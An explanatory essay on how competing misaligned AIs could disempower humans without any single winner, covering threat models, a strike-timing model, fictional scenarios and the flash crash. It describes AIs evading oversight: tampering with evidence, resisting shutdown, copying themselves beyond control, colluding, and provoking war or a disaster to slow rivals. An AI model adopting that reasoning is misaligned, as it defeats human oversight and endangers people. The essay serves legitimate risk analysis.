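# Disempowerment of Humans by Competing Misaligned AIs When None of Them Wins

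## What does it mean for humans to lose power when no AI wins?

Disempowerment by competing AIs is a hypothetical way for humanity to lose control of its future. Several AI systems, each with goals its makers never intended, compete to seize computing power, energy, money and weapons. None of them ends up ruling the world, but people still lose control because human power depends on the same resources the AIs are seizing. Nobody has observed this, and the case for taking it seriously rests on philosophical argument, economic models, historical comparison and some small experiments.

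Most writing about loss of control assumes a single winner. The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes the belief behind much of the debate, which is that either whoever first builds an AI with general human-level ability keeps that lead forever, or that first AI has the wrong goals and kills everyone. Without a single winner, the fate of humans depends on how several AIs treat one another and how that affects the people caught between them.

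### Terms

A *misaligned AI* pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. For example, a firm might train a system to raise the firm's reported profits, and the system might learn to falsify the reports. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) trace the problem to training. Developers reward a stand-in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Good behaviour in training is also weak evidence about a system's goals, since many goals can produce the same behaviour. Experts disagree about how serious the danger is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or more. In a review the same year, Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that the danger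 is large or that there is none.

*Disempowerment* is the lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide what happens to it, whether or not people survive. Disempowered humans would be like villagers whose valley a distant government plans to flood. The villagers may get better houses, but they cannot stop the dam. Humans can be disempowered in this sense even if no one else gains the power they lost. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise argues that AI can cause humans to lose control without "gaining control" itself.

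The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *singleton* for a single decision-maker at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its rule. According to Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, but not a world government with independent space colonies within reach.

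A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world if it chooses. The American atomic monopoly after 1945 is a common but disputed test case. In the comments under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities at once. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

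An AI needs less power to do enormous damage than to rule. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, therefore adds a lower threshold, the "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Several AIs could pass this threshold at the same time while none came near Bostrom's higher one, and humans might then lose power with no AI winning.

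A *multipolar outcome* is one in which several powerful agents coexist and none can overrule the rest, as is roughly the case with today's nuclear-armed great powers. A *fast takeoff* is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within days to months. For example, a system might do a competent engineer's work in March and by May produce designs no human team can follow. The usual explanation is a loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which yields better AI, which speeds up the research again. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents may already show the early stages of this loop. They also report the sceptics' reply that new ideas still have to go through procurement and production.

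### Why unrelated goals lead to the same resources

Three AIs could have entirely different goals, such as proving theorems, pushing a number in a database as high as possible, and never being switched off. All three would still do better with more processors, the electricity to run them, money to buy both, and a way to stop others from taking these away. This idea is called instrumental convergence, and it holds that resources, power and survival improve an AI's chances of achieving almost any goal.

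The argument does not assume that the AIs are hostile to humans. Rendall and colleagues use the physicist Stephen Hawking's comparison of humans facing a superintelligent AI to ants whose hill is in the way of a hydroelectric project, where the engineer floods the ants without bearing them any ill will.

An AI could benefit from more power without finding it worth seizing. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) objects that an AI balancing several objectives may find that its best plan does not involve controlling the world. The objection is fair, and it would be somewhat reassuring if there were only one AI, but the presence of rivals weakens it. An AI that wants little still has to protect what it has. Sotala points out that an AI which turns on its creators might want only the room to act on its own and to defeat takeover attempts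 by stronger AIs. AIs that do not put power first are also likely to lose influence to those that do, so the argument for human disempowerment can hold even if only some of the AIs seek power.

Much the same reasoning suggests that two AIs misaligned with humans are probably misaligned with each other. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI risk, found 14 versions, from 12 speakers, of an argument that runs from misaligned goals through resource acquisition to catastrophe. One step is the claim that most possible goals have no place for humans. If so, most of them have no place for some other AI's goal either. If two companies independently failed to give their systems the intended goal, the systems would end up with the same wrong goal only by luck, because there are countless ways to fail. Even matching goals may not prevent conflict, since two systems that each want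 to secure *their own* survival are potential rivals.

The assumption that the AIs are independent is weak. Copies of one model share its goal, and models trained on similar data with similar methods may become misaligned in the same way. Bostrom notes that if all advanced minds came to hold the same values, they would together count as a singleton. So it is reasonable to assume by default that AIs from separate developers are misaligned with each other, but much less safe to assume this of closely related models.

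### Three ways to lose control

In the familiar story of AI takeover, one AI gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it against humans and other AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in *The Polarity Problem* that an AI with plans has a motive to make sure no other agent is strong enough to block them.

AIs that are each too weak to win alone might also act together against humans. They could pool their resources, remove human control and divide what they gain under whatever agreement they can get each other to keep.

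Humans can also lose power as a by-product of competition between AIs. For example, one AI might seize a power station before its rival can, leaving the city it supplied without electricity. No AI has to defeat the others for this to happen. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a multipolar world is on balance safer than a world with one superintelligence, but they warn that humanity could end up a "civilian casualty" of long, fruitless warfare between AIs. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) raises the possibility that one of two misaligned AIs deliberately confronts humans first to gain an advantage over the other. The paper also conjectures, without proof, that if confrontation benefits even one AI in a group, the only equilibrium (a state in which nobody gains by changing course alone) involves some conflict.

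Keeping several AIs at equal strength makes it harder for one of them to take over, and keeping them suspicious of each other makes it harder for them to conspire. But both measures could make a destructive contest between them more likely.

### The slow erosion of human influence

People can also lose power without any contest or seizure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without them. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who cooperate. Voting and consumer choice give people explicit control, but much of their influence comes less visibly from the need for their work.

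Once machines do that work better and more cheaply, the dependence ends. Most income no longer goes to workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens. People might stay rich while their share of influence shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Or they might struggle to meet basic needs as AIs outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials, which they call absolute disempowerment. Either could happen without any AI scheming for power, even if each AI did what its designers intended.

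Gradual disempowerment doesn't require any AI to win either, and if it became absolute, people could lose the same land and power stations as they would in a fast contest. It happens slowly through hiring, investment and legislation, most of it lawful. A contest between misaligned AIs takes days to months and requires AIs that are both willing and able to seize things. The slow process at least gives people time to notice and object, though Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would manage to coordinate. In a fast contest, people have to rely on protections already in place when it begins. Gradual disempowerment could also make a society more vulnerable to such a contest, because a society that has already handed its grids, factories and armies to AIs has less left to defend itself with.

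### A balance that leaves humans out

Humans may have no say even when no AI can overrule the others. Raemon and Dakara, in *Multipolar Scenarios*, define such a scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. Wu defines competition among AIs as a situation in which none can destroy or control the rest. Both definitions describe relations among the powerful, and neither requires that humans keep any power. Wu argues that competition is probably safer for humans than a single ruler, but also describes a worst case that fits the definition, in which AIs run the planet, exploit people as long as people are useful, and later do not care if famine or disease wipes them out.

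In a hypothetical world with three parties, A and B each hold 45% of the electricity supply and C holds 10%. If A attacked B, it would capture 10 points and lose 20 to B's retaliation, so A leaves B alone, and B leaves A alone for the same reason. C cannot retaliate, and A or B would lose only a tenth of a point for each point it took from C. Both therefore take from C, and each has reason to hurry because the other will take whatever it leaves. A and B end up with about half the supply each, and C has none. The world remains multipolar throughout, since neither A nor B can ever overrule the other.

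B might object to A's gains because they make A stronger, but it can restore the balance by taking an equal share from C, which is far less damaging to B than a war with A. C survives if it can make itself hard to rob, or if A or B needs its help. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put some hope in the second possibility, pointing to small states that gain influence by joining coalitions. Deterrence between A and B does not by itself give C either protection.

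### How the idea developed

Bostrom's paper on singletons listed dangers of a world without one, including arms races and a race to colonise space that burns up resources everyone might have shared. He still thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. His later book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a chapter on multipolar scenarios, much of it about economics. Cheap machine substitutes drive wages down to what the machines cost, perhaps below what a person needs to live, while people who own capital become very wealthy. This scenario assumes strong protection of property. If competing AIs seized property instead, human owners would also lose the wealth that protected them from falling wages.

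As stories of AI takeover multiplied, writers on AI risk began to sort them by three variables: how suddenly AI improves, whether one AI or many take control, and what went wrong with the AIs' goals. Developers may have trained a system for the wrong objective, or the system may have learned a different one from the one they trained for. The AI researchers Andrew Critch, Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the best-known alternatives to the classic "brain in a box" scenario.

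| Story | Improvement | AIs in control | How humans lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Sudden | One | A single system becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's and takes over |
| Flash economy (Critch) | Sudden, over several months | Several | The systems split the planet into sectors and use up what people need to live |
| What failure looks like (Christiano) | Gradual | Many | People delegate more and more, until they cannot take control back |
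| Soft takeoff (Kokotajlo) | Gradual | Many at first, then one | One system buys more hardware, improves faster and defeats the rest |

Critch also describes a similar but slower scenario than the flash economy, called the "production web". A fast contest among misaligned AIs most resembles the flash economy, where systems that aim only at production eventually deplete farmland, drinking water and oxygen. However, the systems in that scenario agree early on to divide the Earth to avoid conflict, and the three variables don't determine whether AIs would reach such an agreement or fight. If they fight, would the competition strip humans of power, or would the rivals have reasons to leave them some? And would the competition last, or would it lead to a bargain or a single winner?

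## How might a fast contest between misaligned AIs unfold?

If misaligned AIs fought over resources, the fight would probably start before any of them was sure of winning. Several AIs would reach similar capability at about the same time. Each would see that waiting would bring more or stronger rivals, so it would try to seize resources first, at people's expense. Each step in this scenario relies on assumptions, some of which are hard to reconcile with each other.

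### From several AIs to a scramble

The chain starts from the assumption that no developer has a long lead. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the research group AI Futures Project, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a close race now looks more likely than it did in early 2024. OpenAI was ahead then, mostly because it had started using large amounts of compute first, and compute has since turned out less concentrated than he expected.

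During a fast takeoff, AIs developed only weeks apart may differ greatly in ability. An AI eight weeks behind the leader has a quarter of its ability if ability doubles every four weeks, and 1/256 if it doubles every week. Lifland also suspects that small leads grow by themselves at very high capability. A better AI gets more out of each chip, so its owner could afford to buy chips from companies with worse AIs. The faster the takeoff, the closer together the AIs have to start for there to be a contest, unless something such as the theft of the leading model closes the gap.

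The next assumption is that waiting is risky, which it might not be for a lone AI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) imagines a misaligned AI that becomes superintelligent in December 2027 but kills nearly everyone only in 2030. Lifland, a co-author, explains that the AI wants an industrial base that can run without humans, and that it has little to lose by waiting because humans almost certainly won't retake control. If it had a rival, it would have more to lose. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes the spread of self-improving AIs as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which whoever attacks first probably wins. That essay is about AIs that obey their owners, but AIs with goals of their own would have much the same incentive if their goals conflict and each can roughly judge how strong the others are.

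A misaligned AI might seize resources without appearing to attack. Lifland doubts that it would gain much by escaping from its developer, because the leading companies control most of the advanced chips and an escaped AI risks uniting people against it. If it stayed, it could take over the company's strategic decisions within months by being better at making them, and then do the same in government. Three comparable AIs might each influence only part of the government, though Lifland thinks officials would probably come to trust one far more than the others. The AIs would then have reason to compete for that trust.

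A contest that lasts only days or months also has to be fought mostly over things that already exist. Even in *AI 2027*, robots need about two years to build up the AIs' industry. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who agree that human-level AI is near still disagree about how quickly it would change the physical world. She suggests measuring this by how many years of ordinary progress, in fields such as batteries and robotics, AI would deliver per calendar year. If the number is low, rival AIs could become far more intelligent than people and still depend on today's power stations and the staff who run them.

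### How people would lose

AIs could crowd people out of the resources people live on, but only once the AIs no longer need people. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models AIs that bid against each other for human cooperation. In the model, competition raises the share that people receive, but human cooperation loses its value as the AIs stop depending on it, however many AIs are bidding.

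Attacks that AIs aim at each other could also harm people, since hospitals and water pumps often draw on the same grid as data centres. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) supports the general idea that an AI can disempower people unintentionally. This small-scale experiment placed an AI assistant in simulated environments with a user to help and a bystander. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of the environments, depending on the conditions. More capable assistants did not always do more damage, and the assistant's objective made a large difference. These assistants were only trying to help their users, so we can't infer from the experiment how much harm AIs would do if they were fighting each other.

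Finally, an AI could act through people, for instance by persuading a government to bomb the data centre where a rival AI runs. The people involved would still appear to be making the decisions. This would work only if officials trusted the AI's advice or were afraid to do without it.

### When should an AI strike?

The blogger titotal built a simple model of an AI's choice between attacking now and waiting. P(t) is the AI's chance of defeating humanity if it attacks at time t. It then has to defeat the other AIs as well. If there are N(t) AIs in the running, itself included, and all have equal odds, it wins that second fight with probability 1/N(t). Its chance of final success is therefore

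S(t) = P(t) / N(t)

N is an *effective* number. A rival counts as less than one if older AIs have used their head start to hold it back, and as more than one if it has learned from its predecessors' mistakes.

In titotal's first case, P starts at 1% and doubles every year until it reaches 100%, while N grows more slowly. In the reverse case, N grows faster than P. The table shows both cases, assuming the slower of the two grows 50% a year.

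| Years waited | Final chance if P doubles and N grows by half | Final chance if P grows by half and N doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 0.1% |

In the first case, the AI's best strategy is to wait a little over six and a half years, until P reaches 100%, and then attack with about a 6.8% chance of success. Waiting longer would not improve its chance against humanity, and the number of rivals would keep rising. In the reverse case, its chance of success falls from the first day, so it should attack immediately, when that chance is 1%.

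In the reverse case, waiting is a mistake whether the AI's chance starts at 10% or 0.001%. Each year of waiting multiplies its final chance by the growth factor of P divided by the growth factor of N, and here that ratio is below one. Titotal calls this the kamikaze scenario. The AIs that improve most slowly have the most reason to attack immediately, since any delay lets a better AI appear.

Rivals also limit how much an AI can gain by waiting. P can never exceed 100%, so the final chance can never exceed 1/N. An AI with a 1% chance of winning outright today therefore gains nothing by waiting until there are 100 equal contenders. Competition also favours quick, risky plans. In the table's first case, a plan with a 50% chance of defeating humanity that was ready after three years would give a final chance of nearly 15%, twice what the AI would have if it waited until it was certain to defeat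 humanity.

Titotal expects the number of competing AIs to grow quickly because developers keep replacing their software. If a new version has slightly different goals, the old version gains nothing when the new one succeeds, so the two are rivals. A test version that knows its developers will replace it has even less time to act. An AI might therefore try to slow the arrival of competitors, perhaps by provoking a limited disaster that frightens people away from building more AIs. In one of titotal's examples, an AI that does this in year three raises its final odds of takeover from 1% to 2%, even though the effort on its own would halve them. If the slowdown takes six years to arrange, too many rivals exist by then, and the AI has better odds if it attempts a takeover at the start.

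Titotal presents the curves as illustrations, not forecasts. The order of the two fights is a strong assumption. A weapon that defeated humanity might also defeat the other AIs, so they would have good reason to help people stop whichever AI was closest to having one. Humans might survive for a while by playing the AIs off against each other. Titotal also considers alliances between AIs, but expects them to break down because an AI would gain an advantage by striking first.

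### Would there be warnings?

From this, titotal concludes that a slow takeover could not happen quietly. AIs would differ in their goals, growth rates and estimates of their own chances of success, so some would attack far too early and fail. Others would sabotage new projects or inform on their rivals to win people's trust. People would see a long series of failed attacks and might use the time to improve their defences.

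He also says that most of this is irrelevant if an early AI can overpower humanity within months. Changing the model's years to weeks helps to show why. If an AI's odds double every week, they go from 1% to 100% in under seven weeks. Hardly anyone could train a new competitor in that time, so N barely grows, and the leading AI does best to keep quiet until it is ready. An AI four weeks behind has reason to move first, because its odds are only about 6% when the leader is ready to strike and will soon be zero. A fast takeoff would still include failed attacks, but they would mostly come from the weaker AIs in the last few weeks.

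Warnings that late might be of little use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes the moment when AIs are visibly in charge from the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The point of no return may come well before AIs are visibly in charge. A failed attack helps people only if it happens before that point and leaves them enough time to shut down or secure the other AIs.

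Titotal's conclusion therefore depends on how fast AI improves, and forecasters now expect faster progress than they used to. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Their main reason was the evaluation group METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil gave about 20% to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AIs more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano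 saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) describes the path Christiano has in mind, in which a swarm of AI agents takes control of the company that built it, spreads through the internet's infrastructure and then overthrows the government. That would leave a few months at most for the early failures titotal predicts.

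A slower takeoff would give people more time to learn from failed attacks. *AI 2040*, a plan AI Futures Project published in 2026, would delay superintelligence until 2040 and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. By titotal's reasoning, this would add contenders, but it would also spread any failed attacks over years.

### Agent-4 and its rivals

Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, January 2026) is a detailed story of a fast contest. It starts from *AI 2027* and changes two things. The leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, now has two competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind. OpenBrain's misaligned AI, Agent-4, also resists when people try to shut it down.

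Competition pushes the companies to release their AIs early. A NeuroMorph system removes a safety check from hospital software to make it run faster, and four patients die. The deaths turn the public and Congress against the industry. By September 2027 Agent-4 is better than human experts at AI research and many other things, and it is working against its developers. It expects them to find out. Escaping alone would leave it with few chips and no allies, so it lets Chinese agents steal a copy. China's leading AI, Deep-1, is also misaligned, and the two start working together. Deep-1 becomes much more capable, and its developers rename it Deep-2.

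In America, a leaked memo about Agent-4 leads the President to order Agent-4 and Elara-3, the AI built by Elaris, to test each other for misalignment. Elara-3 is on the humans' side, but Agent-4 has tampered with the evidence, and the results are ambiguous. The White House shuts Agent-4 down anyway and transfers most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris.

Agent-4 has already placed copies of itself outside American control. It makes itself freely available and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, offering to help them keep up with the United States. Washington threatens sanctions against any country that accepts, and offers 15% of America's AI compute to governments that open their data centres to inspection. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse the deal and start to use Agent-4. Agent-4 then helps criminals and terrorists so that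 governments will need its help against them. As the danger of war grows, many of its hosts put it in charge of aiming their drones and missiles. The AIs are now able to use people in their contest with each other, mostly because people are afraid of other people.

By this time Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their joint chance of taking over the world at 10%, and they expect it to fall as the United States improves Elara-3. In titotal's model they should attack at once. They try to provoke a war. An Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States retaliates against Iran but goes no further. The two AIs then decide to bargain, an option that titotal's formula leaves out. Even an AI that doesn't mind risk should prefer a fairly reliable three quarters of the universe to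 a 10% chance of all of it.

The deal gives 50% of space to Deep-2, 25% to Agent-4 and 25% to Elara-3 on behalf of the United States and its allies. Elara-3 also keeps Earth, which the other two care little about. Deep-2 and Agent-4 would probably lose a war, but they get most of space because Elara-3 dreads the deaths a war would cause and would rather accept a small share than risk everything. Neither side trusts the other to keep its word, so they design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making suitable chips takes nearly a year. Until the chips are ready, governments shut down about 90% of AI computing power and accept intense surveillance. Most of these governments think they have signed an arms control treaty. Apart from the AIs, only the highest levels of the American government know about the division of space.

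People keep Earth and a quarter of space in this story, but their loss is partial only because one of the three AIs is aligned. Some people lose more than others, since Elara-3 later helps overthrow authoritarian governments and set up an American-led world government. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs strike a similar bargain, but both are misaligned. They agree on a shared successor, which kills nearly everyone in 2030. That ending is the better guide to a contest in which every AI is misaligned, as in the chain above.

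Veld's colleagues had doubts about the plot. Kokotajlo found it "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", and thought that the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or that there might have been a third world war. He still took it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the war games his group runs. Veld concedes that the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed, after which Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have attempted a takeover amid a world war. He chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to work out. Elara-3 turns out well partly because Veld is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. He tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it served many nations, but both ran into problems, and he doesn't know whether those problems reflect the world or the limits of his imagination. The scenario is much more useful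 for showing how the steps could connect than as evidence about how such a contest would end.

### Scott Alexander's slower stories

The writer Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had earlier sketched several stories in which many AIs gain power over three or four years. He drew on conversations with Kokotajlo and on a report by the researcher Tom Davidson, which forecasts a fast AI takeoff without sudden jumps. In these stories, no single AI gets far enough ahead to seize everything. People hand over the economy a piece at a time, and their fate depends on how the AIs deal with one another.

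In the luckier story, the AIs are each slightly misaligned in a different way. They have so many different goals that they find it useful to keep something like the existing system of law and property. People end up somewhat like Native Americans in the United States today, poorer and with little influence, but protected by the same laws as everyone else. Kokotajlo gave this about a 5% chance of working.

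The darker story compares the arrival of AI to that of Cortés in Mexico. At first, people can do enough damage that fighting them isn't worthwhile for the AIs, but this protection disappears as the AIs grow. People might then survive if some AIs feared that whoever robbed humans would rob them next. But humans may be so unlike AIs that the AIs could all agree to get rid of humans without fearing they would be next.

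Alexander also asks why people wouldn't stop building AIs once they saw the danger. He answers that Native American leaders knew what Europeans were doing and still invited them in. The losing side in a civil war would offer the British a foothold in return for help, and its enemies then had to turn to the French. Veld's host governments do much the same, but over weeks rather than generations.

In these scenarios, how humans fare depends heavily on how many separate goals the AIs have. Kokotajlo imagined three to ten companies, each with one base model whose copies share the same values. The copies would act as a bloc with no need for laws that protect minorities, and the blocs would make treaties with each other without involving people. If later training gave the copies different values, they would form many small factions, with more room for humans among them. Alexander asked whether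 it was worth promoting such variety on purpose. Kokotajlo was not very enthusiastic, because the benefit depends on a long chain of assumptions.

Alexander also suggests an amnesty in which misaligned AIs that confess receive some of what they want, such as their own data centre with free electricity. An AI that faces titotal's 1% odds would have good reason to accept, and its confession could help developers find out where training went wrong. Kokotajlo worried mainly that people would not keep their promise. AIs have no legal right to enforce it, and a frightened public might insist on switching the AI off. An AI that expected this would have little reason to confess.

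## Why would people drop out of the decisions?

In the scenarios above, people hand companies, armies and economies over to AIs before any AI has to take them by force. They might do this for sensible reasons. If a rival's AI acts without waiting for human approval, every minute a person spends checking a decision gives the rival another minute to act. If the rival's AI is fast enough, the delay does more harm than the mistakes that checking would prevent.

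### When a human check stops paying

A company or an army gains from keeping a human check only while

chance of an AI error × chance that the person catches it × loss averted > length of the delay × cost of each unit of delay

Suppose a company's AI is ready to sign a contract for a year's electricity. There is a 2% chance that the contract is bad, which would cost the company $1 million. A person who spends ten minutes on each contract catches half of the bad ones, so the review is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $10,000. Meanwhile, a rival's AI is buying from the same power stations, and each of its purchases adds $100 to what the company will pay.

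| How often the rival buys | Purchases during a ten-minute review | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Every ten minutes | 1 | $100 |
| Every minute | 10 | $1,000 |
| Every six seconds | 100 | $10,000 |
| Every second | 600 | $60,000 |

The review breaks even against a rival that buys every six seconds. A rival that buys every second makes 600 purchases in the ten minutes, so waiting costs six times what the review is worth. The company's AI gets no more reliable from the first row to the last, and its reviewer gets no worse.

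Hurrying the reviewer may not help. A one-minute review costs $6,000 against the fastest rival, but it is worth only $2,000 if the reviewer catches just one in ten bad contracts. Review also loses value as the AI improves. If only 0.2% of contracts are bad, the full review is worth $1,000, and the cost of delay against a rival that buys once a minute cancels that out. But if a bad contract would cost $1 billion, the review is worth $10 million, and the company should keep it even against the fastest rival in the table. People would therefore probably give up frequent, small decisions first and keep rare, very costly ones the longest.

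A check may still be needed for safety after it starts to cost the company more than it saves. The company counts only its own losses, so if the contract leaves a town short of power, it ignores the harm to the town. The harm from delay also doesn't always grow steadily. When a missile will land in four minutes, thinking for three minutes may do little harm, but taking one more may be disastrous. The company also has to estimate the chance of an error from the AI's record. A misaligned AI that behaved well for as long as people were checking would have a spotless record, so the company would drop the check when it was most needed.

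### Crashes too fast for people

Stock markets automated early, and they show what fast systems can do when they react mainly to each other. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour, in what is now called the flash crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official report, in which two American market regulators trace the crash to a single large sale.

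At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These futures contracts track the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were probably among the first buyers. They avoid holding many contracts for long, so they soon began to sell.

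Marron (2010), in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, highlights the loop this created, in which the extra trading raised the volume and the higher volume made the program sell faster. Between 2:41 and 2:44, high-frequency traders traded nearly 140,000 contracts but sold only about 2,000 to reduce their own holdings. The price fell about 3% in those minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The high volume made it look as if there were plenty of buyers, but much of it was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly.

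By 2:45:28, standing offers to buy the E-mini covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, the price fell 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second. The exchange's software then halted trading for five seconds, during which traders could still enter and cancel orders. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back where it had started. Many individual shares fell further before recovering. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

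The crash did not require the traders' computers to malfunction. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders traded in the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before. They and the other short-term traders never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The data company Nanex disputes the regulators' account, arguing that the fund's program never placed orders that would trade immediately, although other researchers found that about half of its orders were of that kind.

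The same fund had made a similar sale within the previous year, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May. This suggests that slower selling with people involved was safer, but the market was under more stress on 6 May, which weakens the comparison.

Other crashes are over before anyone could notice them. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, found 18,520 share-price moves from 2006 to 2011 that exceeded 0.8%, lasted under 1.5 seconds and included at least ten steps in a row in the same direction. A chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and most people need about a second to notice a danger and react. Moves lasting 0.1 to 0.2 seconds were about ten times as common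 as those lasting 0.9 to 1 second. The mix of large and small moves also changed at around the limits of human reaction time. Johnson and colleagues conclude that on shorter timescales people drop out and machines alone set the price.

Johnson and colleagues explain the extra crashes with a model in which traders choose among strategies based on recent prices. If there are more strategies than traders, few traders make the same move at once, and price swings grow roughly with the square root of the number of traders, so 100 times as many traders would make swings about 10 times larger. If there are fewer strategies than traders, crowds of traders move together by accident, and the same increase would make swings about 100 times larger, in proportion to the number of traders. Programs that must act within milliseconds have to be simple, so Johnson and colleagues expect them to have few strategies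 to choose from.

The price data do not identify who was trading, and Johnson and colleagues accept that another explanation might fit. If their explanation is right, adding more competing AIs would not make a system stable unless the AIs behaved differently from one another. AIs trained on similar data might crowd together as the trading programs did. However, a superhuman AI might be fast without being simple, and might foresee the crowding.

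### Flash wars and circuit breakers

The defence analyst Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, fears that armies could produce something similar. He warned of a "flash war" in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) and returned to the idea in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Each side automates its weapons because it expects the other to do so. The machines then react to each other so quickly that a small clash could become a large one before any commander understands what is happening. Scharre quotes Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, asking what the United States should do if its rivals' machines made worse decisions but made them faster. By the rule above, faster rivals make delay more harmful, so even an army that distrusts its own machines may feel it has to let them act.

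Militaries already leave some decisions to machines on a small scale. Since at least the 1980s, warships have carried defences that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a person. Scharre expects it to take several decades for machines to take over fighting along a whole front. A fast takeoff could shorten that time considerably, although the weapons would still have to be built.

Scharre's main example of what a person can add is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five American nuclear missiles on their way. Petrov knew the system was new and thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. The radar crews he called could see nothing. He put the odds of a real attack at about even and told his superiors it was a false alarm. Scharre doubts that an automated system would have discounted its own readings.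 His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that today's language models can draw on a great deal of context and be trained to be cautious. If they matched Petrov's judgement, a human check would add less. But Petrov also did not want a war, and nobody could count on a misaligned AI to avoid one.

Many officers want people to stay in control, and armies can be slow to change. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior security experts for OpenAI in *AI and International Security* (2026). Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, told them that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the military absorbs it. Other experts warned that AI would leave leaders less time to decide. Pruet and colleagues add that a country is less likely to strike first if it believes it has time to respond to a rival's advance. Speed is therefore dangerous even before any machine fires, because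 it leads countries to believe they don't have that time.

Circuit breakers, which are automatic rules that stop trading when prices move too fast, are a partial remedy in markets. The head of the SEC, the American stock market regulator, told Congress that after the flash crash the stock exchanges proposed a five-minute pause whenever a share in the S&P 500 moved more than 10% within five minutes. According to the regulators' report, quoted in Misunderstood Finance (2010), a pause can work because it gives people time to reconsider their strategies and reset their programs. A circuit breaker lets people decide in advance when the machines must stop, without putting a person back into each decision.

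A circuit breaker works only if everybody has to stop. CME Group could halt the E-mini alone because the contract trades nowhere else. Ordinary shares trade on many exchanges, so if one exchange had paused alone, trading could have moved to the others. The exchanges needed a common rule, and the SEC had the authority to make it binding. A trader that paused alone would only have put itself at a disadvantage, because a rival that acts every second can make 300 moves during a five-minute pause.

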